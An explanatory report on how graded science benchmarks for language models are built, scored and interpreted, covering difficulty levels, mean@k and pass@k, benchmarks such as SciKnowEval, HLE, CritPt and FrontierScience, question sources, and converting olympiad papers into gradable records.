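# Benchmarks for scientific knowledge in language models: building, checking and reading question sets graded by difficulty

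## What a graded science question set is

A graded science question set tests language models on scientific knowledge and problem solving, with questions sorted by difficulty. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of writing and responds to text with text. The question set becomes a benchmark when researchers give many models the same questions under the same conditions and compare their scores. The questions usually come from course materials, science olympiads (competitions for school students) and research problems.

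The field has not settled on a vocabulary. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still inviting comment on which terms the field should standardize, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It therefore helps to define a few terms using a concrete example.

### One question and its parts

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) assembled about 70,000 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science for *SciKnowEval*. One of them asks for the molecular formula of 2-(aminomethyl)-3-oxobutanoic acid. The model first receives an instruction to choose one of four options and reply with the letter alone, then the question and four formulas. The right answer is C5H9NO3. A program picked the wrong options for their close resemblance, character by character, to the right one.

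An *item* is everything needed to ask and score one question, which here means the instruction, the question text, the options and the key. The *reference answer* is the answer the benchmark treats as correct, though answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. The *grader* is whatever compares the model's reply with the reference answer. When the reply is a single letter, a few lines of code are enough.

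The formula question is *closed-ended*, meaning it has one definite, checkable final answer. Many closed-ended questions offer no options, so the model has to produce a number or an expression itself. The grader then has to treat 0.5, 1/2 and "one half" as the same answer. A *rule-based grader* compares answers using fixed rules, while an *LLM judge* is a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether the answer is correct.

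Other questions have no single final answer. A plan for an experiment, for example, is usually graded with a *rubric*, a marking scheme that gives points for specified steps or results, just as an examiner gives a mark for the right conservation law even if the arithmetic that follows is wrong. A person or an LLM judge can apply the rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

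### Why the questions come in levels

A *level* is a group of items meant to be of similar difficulty. Question sets are divided into levels because a single average measures how many questions a model got right, but not the difficulty at which it stopped being able to answer. Here are some of the physics results Feng and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024.

| Level | Physics task | Questions | GPT-4o |
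|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts from research literature | 4,403 | 87.6% |
| Memory | Basic physics exam | 2,375 | 96.6% |
| Comprehension | Close reading of a passage | 400 | 99.5% |
| Reasoning | High-school calculation | 698 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | General physics calculation | 800 | 39.6% |
| Discernment | Laboratory safety test | 605 | 78.7% |
| Application | Qualifying-exam problems | 302 | 3.86 out of 5 |

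GPT-4o scores about 84% on the first five rows combined, counting every question equally. This average mostly reflects how many easy questions the builders happened to include, and it can make the model look better at physics than it is. Calculation makes up only about a sixth of those questions, and the model failed three times in five on the harder calculation task.

Levels also help with *saturation*, the state in which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The close-reading task was already saturated in 2024, when 22 of the 26 models tested, including small ones, scored 97% or more. General physics calculation still separated the same 26 models, with scores from 18.5% to 49.6%. A test can also be too hard to rank models, as in protein design, where every model scored close to zero. A test with several levels is likely to have some that separate the models,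 and the upper levels can continue to do so after the lower ones have saturated.

However, a level can produce a wide spread of scores without measuring the ability it is named for. On that same calculation task, Galactica-6.7B, a small science model that finished 25th of 26 overall, got the same 39.6% as GPT-4o. The two are unlikely to be equally good at physics, so something else was probably affecting the scores.

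### Levels by mental demand and levels by source

A science question can test at least three different things. The first is recall, such as naming the unit of magnetic flux density. The second is applying a known method, such as balancing a chemical equation or finding a molar mass. The third is solving an unfamiliar problem, where the question doesn't indicate which method to use and finding one is the main difficulty. The boundaries depend on the solver as well as the question. An olympiad problem that is unfamiliar to a student is recall for a model that had the worked solution in its training data, which is one reason test builders worry about *contamination*.

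SciKnowEval's five levels are a finer version of this scheme. Their names come from a list of stages of learning in the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, and in plain terms they are:

1. *Memory*: remembering scientific facts and concepts.
2. *Comprehension*: reading a scientific text, picking out its key ideas and relations.
3. *Reasoning*: deduction, calculation and prediction.
4. *Discernment*: making safe and ethical decisions, for instance about toxic substances.
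5. *Application*: using knowledge in realistic work, such as writing a laboratory protocol or designing a molecule.

The levels are very unequal in size. Memory takes up 56% of the questions and application 6%.

The levels only partly rank questions by difficulty. GPT-4o did far better on laboratory safety, at level four, than on calculation, at level three. Part of level four doesn't measure difficulty, because the desired response to a harmful question is a refusal. GPT-4o refused 56% of the harmful biology questions and under 2% of the harmful chemistry ones, and this gap must owe more to how its developers trained it to refuse than to how much chemistry it knew. The placement of individual tasks is also debatable. The formula question above is classed as memory, but few people would remember the answer, and most would draw the molecule and count the atoms.

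The alternative is to grade by source, with course questions at the bottom, olympiad problems above them and research problems at the top. *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used only the middle level, collecting 11,163 problems from 62 international olympiads. GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems and 30% of those in physics. Grading by source takes little work, since teachers and competition juries have already sorted the questions, and anyone can see what "olympiad level" refers to.

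But a question's source can mislead about what answering it requires. One SciKnowEval item, drawn from the biology literature, asks for the term for the limited number of brightness levels that a visual prosthesis can distinguish. The answer is "dynamic range". The item would count as research-level by its source, but it tests vocabulary, and SciKnowEval classifies it under memory. A careful builder would label each item with both its source and what it requires.

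### Counting several attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Testers therefore often ask each question several times. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three questions.

| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
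| B | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1 of 4 |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 4 |

*Mean@k* is the average accuracy over k attempts. Here the model got 5 of 12 attempts right, so mean@4 is 42%. *Pass@k* is the share of questions the model solves at least once in k attempts. It solved A and B at least once, so pass@4 is 2 of 3, or 67%. With *n* questions and $c_i$ correct attempts at question *i*, mean@k is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i/k$, and pass@k is the fraction of questions with $c_i \geq 1$.

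The two figures are equal when a model makes only one attempt at each question, which leads to some confusing labels. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists five repeats and "pass@1" scoring for a set of research-level physics problems. A one-attempt score averaged over five repeats is the same as mean@5.

Mean@k estimates how often a model is right when asked once. Pass@k estimates whether the model can produce a right answer at all, which matters if there is some way to tell right attempts from wrong ones. Guessing can easily inflate pass@k. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a mean@4 of about 25% but a pass@4 of $1-(3/4)^4$, or about 68%. Pass@k is therefore nearly useless for multiple-choice questions unless k is very small.

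A stricter count credits a question only if the model answers it correctly on every attempt. In the example, only question A meets this rule, so the score is 33%. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a count of this kind in *Humanity's First Exam*, which uses elementary tasks that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeat of every prompt in a group of closely related prompts. Scores from repeated attempts should therefore be reported with the counting rule used.

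### A short history

The following is a historical account of five tests. By late 2026, the Intelligence Index, a composite score published by Artificial Analysis, no longer included any of them in its original form.

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of modern tests with GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine English-language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. A model called BERT soon passed human performance on it, and researchers wrote a harder test. Science benchmarks have gone through the same cycle.

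MMLU (2020) consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them scientific, from exams, books and courses. By January 2025 leading models scored above 90%, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives as the reason for building a harder benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, raised the number of answer options to ten. VentureBeat reported that the Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro in version 4.0, in January 2026.

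SciBench (2023) has 789 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from college textbooks, none of them multiple choice. Artificial Analysis doesn't list it among its current or legacy tests, but SciKnowEval still uses some of its problems in the general physics calculation task on which GPT-4o did badly.

GPQA (2023) was designed to contain questions that a web search would not answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, experts with doctorates score 65% on GPQA Diamond, its hardest 198 questions, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. That gap made it a favourite test of scientific reasoning for nearly three years. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index because it was saturated, and the methodology page now lists it under "legacy".

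OlympiadBench (2024) is similar to SciBench but draws on competitions instead of textbooks. It contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese. Artificial Analysis lists neither benchmark among its current or legacy tests.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 3,000 questions later cut to 2,500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, who competed for half a million dollars in prizes. According to Scale AI, about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and 14% require reading a diagram or figure. Early scores were low. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length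 before answering. The paper on HLE, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, appeared in *Nature*.

By late 2026 the original HLE was a legacy test too, but apparently not because of saturation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% when it led the Artificial Analysis ranking on HLE's text-only questions. A revised set, HLE-Diamond, replaced the original, with 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis likewise moved CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics challenges, to the legacy list and now uses a revised version of 70, of which only a hard subset of 40 counts towards the index. A test can therefore become "legacy" because models have saturated it or just because a better version exists.

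The tests are changing in form as well as difficulty. The largest science component in version 5.0 of the index is Terminal-Bench-Science, which requires a model to carry out 70 research workflows at the command line. Models working on the revised CritPt may run code. Only two of the index's nine tests, HLE-Diamond and a test of factual recall, still consist of short questions that a model answers without tools.

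### General models and domain models

A *general model* is a language model trained for broad use, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A *domain model* is a language model trained further on the texts or problems of one field.

- *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge and mixed body of writing.
- *Continued pretraining* is more of the same kind of learning on a narrower body of text, such as chemistry papers.
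- *Fine-tuning* is a later and usually much smaller stage, in which a model learns from examples of the behaviour its developers want, for instance questions paired with good answers.

ChemDFM-13B, a chemistry model in the SciKnowEval comparison, went through all three. Its developers further trained a general model from Meta's Llama family on 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific literature. LlaSMol-Mistral-7B was only fine-tuned, using instructions about describing and generating molecules.

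The *specialization gain* is a domain model's score minus that of a comparable general model, so it depends heavily on which general model is chosen. On SciKnowEval's reaction-prediction task, ChemDFM-13B scored 64%. Feng and colleagues compared it with Llama2-13B-Chat, a general model of the same size, which scored under 4%, so the gain was about 60 percentage points. But blind guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the Llama model was probably not answering in a form the grader could read, and much of the gain may have little to do with chemistry. The gain over GPT-4o, which scored 48% on the same task, is 16 points.

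## Choosing questions for each level: olympiads, courses and research

A benchmark builder can collect existing science questions or ask experts to write new ones. Textbooks and competitions supply many existing questions, but their answers are usually public and may be in a model's training data. New questions avoid that problem, at least at first, but they cost far more, and nobody outside the project has worked through them before they are used to test a model.

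Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sorted six physics benchmarks roughly along this line. They put UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics among the sets drawn from public sources, and CritPt, CMT-Benchmark and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) among those that experts wrote from scratch. Physics students proposed the PHYBench questions, but Ansari and colleagues grouped them with the public material because they are about as hard.

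### Course materials

University courses supply the most questions, and these cover a whole syllabus. *UGPhysics* (2025) contains 5,520 problems from undergraduate exercise books, covering 13 subjects and 59 topics. Earlier benchmarks have far fewer physics questions at this level. By the same paper's count, MMLU has 118 text questions at undergraduate level or above, and GPQA has 227.

The problems are short, averaging 82 tokens for the question and 319 for the solution, so most of them probably need one or two standard methods, carried out correctly. A student usually meets such an exercise at the end of a chapter on the method it needs. The benchmark presents it without the chapter, so the model also has to choose the method.

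Exercise books also contain many problems that an automatically graded benchmark can't use. *UGPhysics* excludes every problem with a picture, as well as proofs, estimates and explanations, which have no definite answer to check. The remaining problems cover the topics of a physics degree better than the skills it teaches. Students learn to read graphs and to estimate a quantity within a factor of ten, for example, but a high score on *UGPhysics* is no evidence that a model can do either.

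The quality of questions varies a great deal between sources. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a set of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate disciplines, at first let students from leading Chinese universities choose the sources. Experts who held or were working towards doctorates then judged the questions too easy or unreliable, and a significant part of the project's early budget had been wasted. After that, only the experts chose sources. They preferred worked examples from textbooks and ranked questions with an answer but no solution last. An expert had to judge the answers to those questions correct before anyone could use them.

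Exercise websites caused the most trouble. Some of their answers were wrong, even ones the sites described as verified, and some of the experts had relied on them too. Several leading models made the same mistakes by the same steps, which suggests that they had learned from those sites. A benchmark that took its answer key from such a site would have rewarded models for repeating its errors. Experts spent more than half an hour cleaning up each suspicious question.

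The SuperGPQA team also found that calculation and reasoning problems that annotators had converted to multiple choice usually separated models better than ready-made multiple-choice questions did. Textbooks don't supply every field equally. The team used a similar number of reference books for each discipline, yet 77% of the questions were in science, engineering and medicine.

Copyright complicates the use of course material. Exercise books are normally under copyright, so a builder who wants to republish the problems needs the publisher's permission, even where scans circulate freely online. University exams usually belong to the university or the examiner. Textbooks with an open licence are easier to use, provided the licence also allows translation and rewording.

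### Olympiads

An olympiad exam often comes with official solutions, a marking scheme and the scores of strong students, which a benchmark builder would otherwise have to pay for. *Physics Supernova* (2025) tested an AI agent on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), which had 406 contestants, 37 of whom won gold. The exam had three theory problems and two experimental ones, each worth ten points. The top tenth of contestants scored about 9, 5 and 8 points on the three theory problems, so a builder knows before testing a model that the second is the hardest of the three. The organisers' scoring criteria are online, and human experts used them to mark the agent's work point by point.

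When questions don't come with human scores, a good substitute is hard to get. *PhysElite* (2026), another olympiad-level physics set, recruited 15 prize-winning students from local secondary schools as a human baseline. This baseline is useful, but the group is small and local compared with the field at an international competition.

Olympiad papers often lack human scores or official marking schemes. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contains 360 problems from 13 physics competition papers set in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out the Chinese and US national olympiads because the team could not get human scores for them. All 13 papers have medal cut-offs, but only seven have official marking schemes.

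Language models also can't take the experimental half of an olympiad, because they can't handle apparatus, and this can distort the comparison with people. On the 2025 Nordic-Baltic paper, Yu and colleagues could test models on questions worth only 43.5 of the 72 marks. The best contestant scored 53.2, so no model could have matched that total.

Another limit is supply, because the IPhO produces only three theory problems a year. A builder who wants hundreds has to go back many years or add other competitions. Adding competitions also provides successive levels of difficulty. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes how students in the United States work their way up from the F=ma exam to the USA Physics Olympiad. Yu and colleagues put F=ma in the easiest of their three groups and the IPhO in the hardest.

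Olympiad juries can't assume that school students know much university physics, so they have to make problems hard with unfamiliar situations and long chains of reasoning. An olympiad is therefore a good test of ingenuity with a small stock of principles, but a model could do very well on one and know little about specialist subjects such as semiconductors or nuclear reactions. The best systems have also reached the maximum score, at least on theory papers. The agent in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* earned full marks every time it took the 2025 paper.

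Olympiad questions are cheap because organisers post many of the papers and solutions free online, so the builder pays mainly for transcription and checking. Free access does not imply a licence to republish, so a builder who wants to distribute the problems, particularly in translation, should ask the organisers.

### Research problems from experts

Published research is a poor source of test questions because few papers pose a question with one definite answer, and a model may have seen the results in training or may find them by searching. CritPt, CMT-Benchmark and HLE all obtained original questions from experts, each in a different way.

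For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 50 physicists for nine months. After at least an hour's introduction to language models and the benchmark's rules, each physicist wrote problems from their own research. The benchmark has 71 *challenges*, which physicists on the project compared to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. The writers also broke the challenges into 190 smaller *checkpoints*.

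Drafts of CritPt challenges usually went through three or more rounds of revision, and a few complex ones went through ten. Researchers in neighbouring areas then reviewed each draft, other physicists checked the algebra, and a science writer edited the text. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average, so the whole set took at least 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

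Condensed matter theory studies how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as superconductivity. Each area of the field has too few specialists for an open call for problems to work well, so Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) assembled an international panel for *CMT-Benchmark*. Its members wrote 50 problems that they would expect a strong member of their own research group to solve, and each problem took hours.

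The panel worked in a shared spreadsheet that could send a draft to four models, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini, and grade the replies. Authors revised their problems to make them harder. Once all four models had failed on a problem, another author checked the solution before it entered the set. The panel found that one reliable way to make models fail was to change a textbook case slightly. For example, given a model of a magnet that has no symmetry to break, some language models still predicted the symmetry-breaking transition of the standard version.

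HLE collected its questions through an open call with prizes. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and they offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. The prize money works out at $200 per question in the final set, not counting people's time. Contributors had to supply a full solution with each question, and questions could not be open-ended or answerable by a web search.

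Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried it. If they answered correctly, the question was rejected. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse than random guessing on average. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and a second round of review approved the final set, which now has 2,500 questions.

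Filtering against models puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage to rival and later models, because the builders removed questions that the filtering models could answer and did not filter against the others. HLE's organisers acknowledge that the low early scores were partly by design. Filtering also lets faulty questions through, because if the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes as a hard one.

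Zhu and colleagues also studied model answers while revising CritPt, but they used them mainly to find ambiguities and loopholes, and avoided choosing questions on the basis of one particular model's failures. That seems the better policy, though it requires questions that are already hard. Ansari and colleagues found that leading models could solve most of the physics questions left in each of the three sets after experts had repaired or removed those they found faulty.

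Commissioning questions simplifies rights because the builder can agree terms with each writer at the start. Builders then decide how much to publish. HLE's organisers released the 2,500 questions and kept another set private. Zhu and colleagues kept the answers to 70 of their 71 challenges private and scored models through a server that accepts only complete sets of answers and at most ten submissions a day.

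### Cutting research down to a checkable question

A whole research project doesn't fit into a benchmark. It may take months and end without a result, and two good researchers may take it in different directions. A benchmark needs a question that every model can attempt from the same starting point and an answer that a grader can check. The question writer therefore has to pick a piece of research whose answer they already know.

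CritPt's writers did this in three main ways. Some changed a published result so that the old answer no longer applied, as a follow-up project might. Others applied a known method to a specific new system, or asked for a difficult intermediate step that a paper had skipped.

Zhu and colleagues published one challenge in full, about detecting errors in a quantum computer. Four physical qubits (the computer's basic units) store the information of two, and this redundancy makes many errors detectable. Whenever the computer applies a gate to two qubits, an error occurs with probability $p$ and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds.

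The first checkpoint asks how closely the final state matches the intended one after a circuit with two such gates. Physicists call this closeness the *fidelity*. Three of the 15 errors happen to leave the intended state unchanged, so each gate does damage with probability $\frac{12}{15}p$, and the fidelity is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{12}{15}p\right)^2.$$

The second checkpoint asks for the fidelity that remains after discarding every run in which the code reveals an error. The answer is

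$$1-\frac{16p^2}{75-120p+64p^2}.$$

If each gate fails with probability $p$ = 1%, discarding the runs in which the code detects an error cuts the shortfall in fidelity from about 1.6% to about 0.002%. The shortfall depends on $p^2$ because the code catches any single harmful error, so only two errors together can go undetected. The full challenge uses a longer circuit with five two-qubit gates and an extra qubit that helps to catch errors. Its answer contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in $p$.

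That answer is deliberately messy. Physics results are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model can guess or remember without doing the derivation, so CritPt uses quantities whose values a model is very unlikely to guess.

In this example, the cutting removes the work of choosing the code, the kind of error to consider and the quantity worth calculating, so the model only has to derive the result. The model can also infer from being asked that a definite answer exists, whereas a researcher often doesn't know this at the start. CritPt's experimental questions concern designing or interpreting an experiment, since a model that only reads and writes text can't run one.

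Well-chosen questions can restore some of the lost judgement. Pan and colleagues included problems about which computing methods would be efficient for a given system, a decision researchers make before calculating anything. CritPt's writers drew on failed attempts and tedious intermediate steps that rarely appear in papers.

Some expert questions mostly test recall, such as the HLE question about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. HLE is best read as a very hard exam, and its organisers say that a high score would not show that a model can do research unaided.

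### FrontierScience, a set with two levels

OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark covers physics, chemistry and biology at two levels, Olympiad and Research, and OpenAI commissioned new questions for both. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the benchmark.

| | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 42 former olympiad medalists or national team coaches | 45 scientists (doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers or professors) |
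| Questions before final selection | Over 500 | Over 200 |
| Published questions | 100 | 60 |
| Form of answer | A number, an expression or a short phrase | An extended written answer |
| Scoring | Match with the reference answer | 10-point rubric, with 7 points counting as success |
| Independent reviews | At least one | At least two |

In one Olympiad question, two masses orbit each other, and the model has to find a point beyond the heavier one where a third body would stay in place relative to both. The answer is a one-line approximate formula for the position. A Research question should take a specialist at least three to five hours. One, about a family of ring-shaped molecules called phthalocyanines, asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the molecule's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible.

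Writing and review followed the same steps at both levels. The writer supplied a question, a full solution and, for Research, a rubric. Other experts in the field checked these against rules on originality, difficulty and whether a grader could mark the answer. If the writer and reviewer could not agree, they discarded the question. A final panel of experts then reviewed the whole set and chose the 160 questions that OpenAI released.

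OpenAI also tested drafts on its own internal models. If a model answered an Olympiad question correctly, the writer had to change the question. If a model scored highly on a Research question, the team discarded or substantially rewrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmark to be somewhat biased against OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first at launch, so its lead may have been larger than the scores suggest.

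The unreleased questions are there to detect contamination. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the unreleased ones may have seen the public ones in training. But experts picked the public set in a final review, not at random, so the gap could also come from differences in quality or difficulty between the two sets.

The Research rubrics can be narrower than their questions. One point in the phthalocyanine rubric is for a specific route that uses sulphur compounds called thiolates, and for explaining how the size of an accompanying ion affects the product. The question doesn't mention thiolates, so that point mostly tests knowledge of a particular piece of chemistry.

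The olympiad-style questions in FrontierScience are new, which protects them from contamination, but unlike questions from real competitions, they have not been sat by contestants. Wang and colleagues did not collect human scores for either level, and the claim that the olympiad level is at least as hard as an international olympiad rests on the judgement of the questions' writers and reviewers.

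The gap between the levels is also hard to interpret. At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. Research questions are probably harder, but they also have a different format and a pass mark, so an answer that earns six points out of ten counts the same as one that earns none. Adding some short-answer questions to the Research level, or reporting average rubric points beside the pass rate, would make the comparison cleaner.

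Even the upper level covers only part of research. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) notes that the benchmark doesn't assess whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

### Questions from review articles

Getting specialist questions from review articles takes much less work, because experts have already selected and explained the field's important results. *AstroMLab 1* (Ting, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used 885 articles published in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics* between 1963 and 2023. The journal invites leading researchers to write its reviews, which average about 40 pages.

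A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about it, making 4,425 in all. It had to write questions that made sense without the article and give each one four options of about equal length. The length rule was necessary because the right answer had tended to be the longest in earlier trials. The model also had to explain each answer and cite the paragraphs that supported it.

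One question asks why very bright quasars (galaxy centres powered by giant black holes) become rarer beyond a certain distance, which means earlier in the history of the universe. The reference answer is that fewer massive black hole "seeds" had been available to grow into giant ones. All four options sound plausible to an outsider, but a solver who knows the literature has little to work out. Although these questions come from research literature, they mostly test recall of what specialists believe.

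Human experts read only a sample of the questions and judged the quality adequate. Ting and colleagues call the method a compromise. Some questions are vague, and answers from older reviews may be out of date, a real risk because the collection goes back to 1963. The team also checked whether Gemini had an advantage on questions it had written, and found that it did worse than comparable models.

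A newly worded question about a fact from a journal article is generally easier to publish than a problem copied from an exercise book, because copyright normally protects the article's text but does not protect the facts in it.

### The sources compared

| Source | Example | What it mainly measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course exercises | *UGPhysics* | Use of standard methods across a syllabus | Proofs, estimates, explanations and laboratory work |
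| Olympiad papers | HiPhO | Ingenuity with school-level principles, with human scores for comparison | Specialist knowledge and experiments |
| New olympiad-style questions | FrontierScience, Olympiad level | Problem solving on unpublished questions | Human scores |
| Research sub-problems with one answer | CritPt and CMT-Benchmark | Long specialist derivations and some choice of method | Choosing the question and coping without a known answer |
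| Research sub-tasks with a rubric | FrontierScience, Research level | Extended specialist analysis | New hypotheses and experiments |
| Exam questions from experts | HLE | Rare knowledge and hard reasoning, in a mixture | Open-ended work |
| Review articles | AstroMLab 1 | Recall of specialist consensus | Calculation and original problem solving |

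## Turning exam papers into questions a model can answer

Olympiad juries write questions for students who have the whole paper, a table of constants and an answer sheet. A language model has only what the benchmark sends it, usually text and perhaps an image. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide what to include with each question, how to handle figures and what form the answer should take, and each of these choices can affect the scores.

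### From PDF to record

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, converted thirteen olympiad papers in physics, chemistry and biology, set between 2023 and 2026. They worked in five stages:

1. *Collect.* A curator gathers the official problems, figures, answer keys, solutions and marking schemes.
2. *Parse.* Software turns each PDF page into an image, and text-recognition programs and models that can read images turn the image into text.
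3. *Normalize.* The text goes into named fields, which are the same for every exam.
4. *Audit.* Olympiad medalists check that nothing is missing, that the figures belong to the right questions, that the answers match the originals and that the points add up.
5. *Export.* A program writes one row for each subpart, linked in order to the other parts of the same problem.

Parsing easily damages numbers. In a plain text extraction of one American astronomy paper, 1.2 × 10²⁹ comes out as "1.2 ˆ 1029", with the exponent no longer raised. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, had similar problems converting 11 physics textbooks and the papers of six olympiads. They first used fixed rules to repair broken superscripts, damaged formulas and missing captions, then used a language model for what the rules couldn't handle. They also needed a separate extraction program for each book and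 competition because the layouts differed.

A language model that repairs damaged text may replace a number with a plausible wrong one, so it helps to have someone who knows the subject compare the result with the original page. It also helps to start from better files, such as LaTeX typesetting source, where exponents are still explicit. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) used LaTeX files to build a set of 300 astronomy olympiad questions in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*.

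A ScienceArena row has these main fields:

| Field | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| `question_text` | The subpart and the background it needs | Input to the model |
| `official_answer` | The final answer | Grading |
| `official_detailed_solution` | The worked solution | Grading |
| `official_rubric` | The steps that earn points | Grading |
| `max_score` | The points available | Grading |
| `release_date` | When the organisers published the paper | Comparison with a model's release date |
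| Source | Where the material came from | Tracing errors |

The grading fields must not leak into the question. Zhao and colleagues' general conversion prompt gives a model both the question and the official solution, and asks it to describe any figure fully enough for a solver who can't see it. A model that has just read the solution could easily include part of the answer in the description. For the four 2026 exam papers that they tested under stricter rules, they had a model prepare the text version from the question pages alone, then reviewed each item. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a chemistry benchmark, similarly keeps drawings from the marking scheme in a separate field that never enters the model's input.

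### The gravitational atom as a record

The first question in the *2026 National Astronomy Competition* (2026), the exam that selects students for the US astronomy olympiad training camp, is short enough to convert in full. It describes an "atom" in which gravity alone holds an electron in orbit around a neutron. The orbital angular momentum is ħ, as it is for the electron in Bohr's early model of hydrogen, and the student has to find the radius.

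The neutron is about 1,839 times as heavy as the electron, so the official solution treats it as fixed. Gravity supplies the force that keeps the electron on its circle:

$$\frac{G m_n m_e}{r^2} = \frac{m_e v^2}{r}.$$

The angular momentum is $m_e v r = \hbar$, so the speed is $v = \hbar/(m_e r)$. Substituting this on the right gives

$$\frac{G m_n m_e}{r^2} = \frac{\hbar^2}{m_e r^3},$$

and solving for the radius gives

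$$r = \frac{\hbar^2}{G\, m_e^2\, m_n} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}\ \text{m}.$$

That is about 13 trillion light years, far larger than the observable universe. A record for the item could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | National Astronomy Competition 2026, question 1 |
| Question | Gravity alone binds an electron to a neutron. The orbital angular momentum is ħ. By analogy with Bohr's model of hydrogen, find the radius of the orbit. |
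| Constants | $h$ = 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ J s; $G$ = 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²; $m_n$ = 1.675 × 10⁻²⁷ kg; $m_e$ = 9.110 × 10⁻³¹ kg |
| Images | None |
| Answer type | Number with a unit of length |
| Reference answer | 1.199 × 10²⁹ m |
| Tolerance | ±3% |
| Rubric | 2 points for the force balance with angular momentum ħ, 2 for the combined equation, 3 for the formula for $r$, 3 for the number |

The constants are included because contestants had them in a table. The tolerance is a judgement, since the official solution gives no range for this question. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) trained a physics model with a rule-based grader that accepts numbers within 1% of the reference. That tolerance would be slightly too strict here because it would reject one of the official answers. The official solution also gives the radius as 1.3 × 10¹³ light years, a rounded figure that converts to 1.23 × 10²⁹ m, which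 is nearly 3% too high.

Widening the tolerance to 3% does little harm, because the likely mistakes are much larger. Using $h$ instead of $\hbar$ makes the radius 39 times too big, and swapping the two masses makes it 1,839 times too small. Allowing for the neutron's motion changes the result by 0.05%, so a solver who includes it still passes.

One tolerance won't suit a whole exam, though. In the same paper, the examiners accept 65° to 67° for the altitude of a star, but 3,900 to 6,400 parsecs for the distance to a star cluster, because students estimate the distance by comparing graphs. A builder should copy such ranges into the record wherever examiners supply them.

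With the rubric in the record, a grader can give a model 7 points out of 10 for deriving the right formula, even if the final number is wrong.

### Multi-part problems

Most olympiad problems have several parts that share a setup. One question on the same astronomy paper is about Enceladus, a moon of Saturn that erupts jets of water. The paper lists the moon's radius, ice thickness, density and gravity once, before part (a). Part (b) asks for the pressure needed to produce the observed speed of the jets (the answer is 8.3 × 10⁷ pascals). Part (c) asks for the pressure from the weight of the ice, and whether it could explain that speed.

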